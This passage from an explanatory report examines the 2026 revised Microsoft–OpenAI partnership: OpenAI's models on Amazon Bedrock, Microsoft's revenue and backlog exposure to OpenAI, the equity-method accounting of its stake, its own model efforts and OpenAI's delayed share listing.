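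API exclusivity was probably worth less to Microsoft than it had been in 2023, when a business that wanted the best available model had a strong reason to open an Azure account. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) described Amazon watching its cloud customers take AI work to Microsoft for three years. By 2026 a business on Amazon's cloud could choose Anthropic's Claude without moving. When one did, exclusivity brought Azure no new customer and lost OpenAI a sale, which also hurt Microsoft as a shareholder in OpenAI.

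Nadella said that more than 10,000 Microsoft customers had used more than one model on Azure's Foundry service, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in three months. David Berry, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft could now offer whichever developer's models were strongest, while OpenAI would have to beat its competitors to win a place on other clouds.

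Microsoft's investors had become concerned about its dependence on OpenAI. Foley reported that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% (about $281 billion) of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders at the end of 2025. Some investors doubted that OpenAI would become profitable. The April deal did not reduce that backlog, but it made OpenAI better able to pay by letting it sell in more places and limiting what it owed.

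The exclusivity clauses had also drawn questions from the European Commission since 2024, and Reuters wrote that dropping them might help Microsoft with competition authorities in Britain, the United States and Europe. Wes Miller, another analyst at Directions on Microsoft, thought the change "should help distract regulators". The agreement removed the clearest restriction on competitors, but Microsoft still owns a large part of OpenAI and supplies much of its computing.

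TechCrunch concluded that both companies had won. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and accepted a cap on its income, but the cap costs it money only if OpenAI takes in more than $190 billion, and Microsoft's shares would probably be worth far more in that case. Microsoft also owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would indirectly own about a quarter of anything OpenAI saved, or roughly $24 billion of the reported $97 billion. If OpenAI falls well short of its targets, Microsoft will still receive the full 20% through 2030 and will have stopped making its own payments.

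### How Amazon and investors reacted

Microsoft's shares fell at first, by nearly 3% according to an early Reuters report, *Microsoft Reaches End of Exclusive Access to OpenAI Technology* (2026), and by 1.3% according to a later version, which reported a 0.3% gain by midday. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were up 2.3% and Amazon's were down 0.7%. Price changes this small can have many causes, but they do not suggest that investors thought the end of exclusivity would seriously hurt Microsoft or greatly benefit Amazon. The dispute over the Amazon deal had been public for weeks, so some investors may have expected the change.

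Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI's models would be available to Amazon's cloud customers "in the coming weeks". A limited preview opened the next day. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told Bloomberg Television that customers had been asking for this "for a really long time".

Foley thought the agreement mostly gave Microsoft's approval to what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both Amazon and Google. That was true of renting computers, but neither company had been able to sell OpenAI's ordinary API. Amazon had already been preparing to do so. Garman told Sources that the partnership had been in motion for "the last six to nine months", so work on it began between late July and late October 2025, while OpenAI and Microsoft were still negotiating the agreement that kept the API on Azure.

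## May to December 2026: how the new terms have worked so far

The April terms appear to have stayed in force for the rest of the year. On 28 July 2026, a regional news outlet reported a "reset" of the partnership, but it was probably repeating the April news. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, lists only October 2025 and April 2026 as dates on which the company extended the partnership. The report covers the year to June but includes a share count from 23 July, so Microsoft finished it no more than five days before the supposed reset. No new terms have come to light since.

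### OpenAI's products on Amazon's cloud

OpenAI has used its new freedom most visibly by offering its models on Amazon's Bedrock. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) said its models had been running there for "less than 6 months". The limited preview had opened in April, so OpenAI was presumably counting from a wider release in June or later.

By the start of November, Amazon's Canadian customers could use seven OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026), a summary of an Amazon post. Amazon processes their requests in North America, but not necessarily in Canada. AiSeek also mentions a launch on GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. OpenAI already had permission to sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, so some GovCloud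 sales may not have depended on the April agreement.

In November OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large companies, through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for other firms' software. ChatGPT is not an API product, so the October 2025 rules would probably have allowed this too. Codex is also available on Amazon Bedrock.

The agent service that caused the dispute with Microsoft has progressed more slowly. Bedrock Managed Agents, which does much the same job as the stateful runtime planned in February, was still in public preview in December.

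OpenAI's newest offerings on Bedrock are for computer security. Eligible customers can use GPT-6 Cyber and two other models to find exploitable flaws in their own software. JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's security models on Bedrock for simulated attacks on its systems, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), which retells OpenAI's announcement. To attract more customers, OpenAI is paying for up to $25 million of Amazon credits, enough to give 500 organisations $50,000 each.

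Neither company gave a sales figure. OpenAI wrote that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" on Bedrock, but did not say whether it meant revenue, customers or use. Fast growth was also easier because OpenAI had started from almost nothing on Bedrock. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's models are on general sale through Amazon, but weak evidence of how much they earn.

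### Whether Azure still comes first

Little public evidence shows whether OpenAI has shipped its products first on Azure, as the April agreement requires. Newsroom America reported in December that a newer security model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, was "coming soon" to Bedrock. The delay could be due to a head start for Azure or to the time Amazon needs to prepare a new model for its machines. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the launch date of each model on each cloud.

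Azure does not seem to have suffered from the competition. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Azure's revenue in the quarter to September rose 48% from a year earlier, to $33.2 billion. Growth in the year to June was 41%, but that figure covered "Azure and other cloud services" and may not be strictly comparable.

This is a weak test, because Microsoft had more demand than it could serve. If a customer moved its OpenAI requests to Amazon, Microsoft could use the freed computers for another customer, and its revenue would barely change. Any loss of customers would show up in its revenue only once Azure had spare capacity.

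### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Accounting rules treat OpenAI as a "related party" of Microsoft because of the size and nature of Microsoft's investment. Microsoft must therefore disclose its sales to OpenAI, which it would not normally do for a single customer. The figures include OpenAI's payments for Azure and the share of revenue it pays to Microsoft.

| | Year to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
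|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI | $24.1 billion | about $10 billion |
| Microsoft's total revenue | $331.8 billion | $92.3 billion |
| OpenAI's part of the total | 7% | nearly 11% |

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports the quarterly figure from Microsoft's filing. Microsoft made more from OpenAI in those three months than from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface computers. It also made slightly more than the $9.5 billion that Michael Wetter had given in his recorded testimony as its total revenue from the relationship.

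Microsoft does not report the revenue share separately from the payments for computing, but the split can be roughly estimated. OpenAI's sales were running at a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, halfway through Microsoft's financial year. At the reported 20%, Microsoft's share for the year would have been about $4 billion, leaving about $20 billion for computing. This assumes that OpenAI's sales grew steadily and that Microsoft records its share when OpenAI makes the sales.

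Microsoft's investment now funds very little of OpenAI's spending on Azure, whereas in 2019 it funded much of it. Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment by September 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025), and $11.9 billion by June 2026. The roughly $0.3 billion it put in over those nine months was a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent with it. The rest came from OpenAI's customers and, because OpenAI loses money, from its other investors.

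At the end of June OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, which is not by itself a sign that it was struggling to pay. The debt equals three months of purchases at the year's average rate, longer than the 30 to 60 days Microsoft generally gives customers to pay. But OpenAI's purchases were growing quickly, and at the September quarter's rate $6.0 billion is only about 55 days' worth. The companies had also agreed in October 2025 to spread the revenue-share payments over a longer period, so some of the debt may not have been due yet.

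### Orders that OpenAI has yet to use

Microsoft also reports the value of what it has yet to deliver under contracts with business customers. The total was $678 billion in June 2026. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for the September quarter, put it at $677 billion.

OpenAI accounted for 45% of the total at the end of 2025, or about $281 billion, mostly because of its $250 billion Azure order. No later percentage has been found, but Microsoft's other figures allow an estimate. Microsoft earned about $34 billion from OpenAI in the 15 months to September 2026, so OpenAI cannot have used up more than about that much of its orders between January and September. If it neither added to its orders nor cancelled any, between $247 billion and $281 billion remained, or 36% to 42% of the September total. OpenAI's share has probably fallen, because other customers' orders grew by at least $52 billion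 in the same nine months.

Microsoft must buy computers before it can deliver on a contract, and it then depends on the customer being able to pay. On its January 2026 earnings call, analysts asked why its contracts averaged 2.5 years when it expected to use the equipment for six, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Microsoft answered that long-term customers had already booked most of the chips it was buying, and that many of those contracts covered the chips' whole useful life. It called the OpenAI contract firm and said orders from all other customers had grown by 28% in a year.

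This answer addresses the risk that Microsoft will have chips without a contract for them more than the risk that OpenAI will be unable to pay for what it has contracted. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft could rent the machines to others, and it would probably find customers while capacity is short. But if OpenAI ran out of money because demand for AI had weakened in general, those customers might be short of money too.

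### How OpenAI changes Microsoft's profit

Microsoft's sales to OpenAI are ordinary revenue. Its stake in OpenAI separately affects its profit, and the effect can be large even without any cash payment.

Microsoft owns too much of OpenAI to treat its stake as a passive investment, but it does not control the company, so it does not add OpenAI's sales and costs to its own. It uses the equity method, under which an investor records its share of the other company's profits and losses every quarter. Microsoft works out its share with a calculation called hypothetical liquidation at book value, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage. It calculates what it would receive if OpenAI closed at the end of the quarter, sold its assets at the values in its accounts, paid its debts and divided the rest among its shareholders. The change in that amount since the previous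 quarter, excluding any money Microsoft has put in or taken out, is Microsoft's profit or loss.

As a simplified example of why the result can swing so widely, suppose an investor owns 30% of a company whose accounts show $20 billion left after debts, and that payouts are exactly proportional to ownership.

| What happens | Left after debts | Investor's stake | Imaginary payout | Investor records |
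|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 billion | 30% | $6.0 billion | – |
| The company loses $10 billion | $10 billion | 30% | $3.0 billion | A loss of $3.0 billion |
| It sells new shares to others for $40 billion | $50 billion | 27% | $13.5 billion | A gain of $10.5 billion |

In the last row, the investor has sold nothing and received nothing. Its stake is smaller but worth more on paper, because new shareholders have paid so much cash into the company. Accountants call this increase a dilution gain.

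OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, OpenAI restructured, and its effect on Microsoft's profit became a $7.6 billion gain. Microsoft (2026) reported a net profit of $38.5 billion for that quarter, up 60% on a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI's effect, the profit was $30.9 billion, up 23%. Microsoft publishes both figures, and the second is the better guide to how its own business is doing.

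OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's net profit has since become small. OpenAI added $5.0 billion over the full year to June 2026, but only about half a billion of that came in January to June. In the September quarter it added $207 million. Microsoft recorded further dilution gains as OpenAI sold shares to new investors, and these probably offset most of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. If OpenAI sells fewer shares in future, more of those losses will show in Microsoft's profit.

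OpenAI certainly lost billions in the quarter to September 2025, but the exact sum is uncertain. Windows Central reported that the loss might have been $11.5 billion, which is about what one gets by dividing Microsoft's $3.1 billion by its 27% stake. That calculation is unreliable because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure and Microsoft's share of a loss need not match its ownership percentage.

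om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explained the gain by saying that OpenAI's valuation had risen faster than Microsoft's percentage had fallen, and that Microsoft "booked the markup". That is only partly right. A high valuation does increase the gain, because new investors pay more for each share. But Microsoft does not record its stake at the price investors would pay for it. In June 2026 all its equity-method investments together stood at $12.0 billion in its accounts, while a quarter of OpenAI was worth about $213 billion at the $852 billion valuation of that spring. Nearly all of Microsoft's gain on OpenAI is still missing from its reported profits. The low recorded value also limits the damage, because an investor normally stops recording losses once its investment has fallen to zero in its accounts.

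### A smaller percentage of a larger company

Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026, according to om.co, which cited Microsoft's quarterly filing. By the end of June, its stake was about 25% on the same basis. The fall reflects the shares OpenAI sold in its funding round that spring. The stake may fall further, because Amazon can still invest $35 billion in OpenAI at the February price. Those shares would reduce Microsoft's stake to about 24% if the 25% figure does not already account for them.

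Microsoft has little reason to object. At the spring valuation, its 25% stake is worth more than 1.5 times what its 27% stake was worth in October 2025, and the new money helps OpenAI pay its Azure bills.

### How much of Microsoft's AI business is OpenAI

One estimate puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales at about 70%. Microsoft has not confirmed any such figure, but two of its own numbers imply a similar share. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and on its April earnings call it told investors that its AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year.

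The $24.1 billion is what Microsoft earned over twelve months, while the $37 billion is what it would earn in a year if sales stayed at their early 2026 level. Sales had been much lower the previous summer, so the total for the financial year was probably less than $37 billion. How much less depends on how Microsoft defines an annual rate.

| Assumption about the $37 billion | AI sales in the year to June 2026 | OpenAI's part |
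|---|---|---|
| It equals the whole year's sales | $37 billion | 65% |
| It is the March quarter's sales times four, with steady growth before and after | about $34 billion | 70% |
| Microsoft reached that rate only at the end of March, with the same growth | about $31 billion | 77% |

The arithmetic therefore supports a figure of around 70%, but only if Microsoft counts all the money from OpenAI as AI sales. Microsoft has not defined its "AI business" precisely enough to show whether it does. It might leave out what OpenAI pays to rent ordinary computers from Azure, and it might also leave out the revenue share. Without the estimated $4 billion of revenue share, OpenAI's part in the middle row drops to 58%.

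OpenAI probably accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI sales. Microsoft does not publish the figures needed for a more exact percentage. The estimate also does not measure how much of Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI's technology, because a company that pays for Copilot counts as Microsoft's own customer even if an OpenAI model writes every answer.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has been trying to reduce that technical dependence. It already offered Anthropic's models to customers, and in April 2026 it began announcing more models of its own.

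The April agreement weakened the financial case for Microsoft's own models in one respect. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales, so when it uses an OpenAI model in Copilot, it pays only for the computing. Its own model saves money only if it needs less computing for the same work. Small models built for one task often do, and Nadella had said he wanted that kind. Microsoft's stronger reason to build its own models is still to protect itself for when the licence ends in 2032.

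Judging by its accounts, Microsoft does not appear to be trying to match OpenAI's research. Its spending on research and development, which includes the cost of training AI models, rose by 9% to $35.6 billion in the year to June 2026, while revenue rose twice as fast. Part of the $3.1 billion increase went to higher costs at Xbox. OpenAI expects to spend roughly $122 billion on research computing by 2028. Microsoft's figure may understate its effort a little, because companies spread the cost of new chips over several years, but the gap is still very large.

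Microsoft has become less dependent on OpenAI for models but more dependent on it as a customer. It has more models to choose from than in 2023, when OpenAI supplied nearly all of its most capable ones. But OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue rose from 7% over the year to June to nearly 11% in the following quarter. New models from Microsoft won't change that share, which will fall only if revenue from other customers grows faster or OpenAI moves its spending elsewhere.

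### The postponed share listing

OpenAI's ability to keep paying depends on sales and investors, and the company had hoped to raise money from the stock market. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, and said it was disclosing this because it expected the news to leak. A confidential submission lets regulators review a company's accounts and contracts before the public sees them, and does not oblige the company to go ahead with a listing.

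Some executives had thought OpenAI could list by the end of 2026. In September, however, Altman said that OpenAI would not rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI has been seeking private investment. EconoTimes reported that in September OpenAI aimed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, and it lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Radar Digital, a small news site, reported in *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by 2 December, but this figure needs confirmation.

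The lower target is almost 50% above the spring valuation, so investors were objecting more to the price than to the company. At $1.25 trillion, Microsoft's stake would be worth about $310 billion, and a $20 billion round would reduce that stake by less than half a percentage point. The amount raised matters more to Microsoft than the valuation. OpenAI bought about $10 billion of services from Microsoft in one quarter, including revenue share, so $20 billion would cover only about six months of payments at that rate.

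The delay also postpones one of the events that would require Amazon to invest its remaining $35 billion, though a 2027 listing would still come before that commitment lapses.
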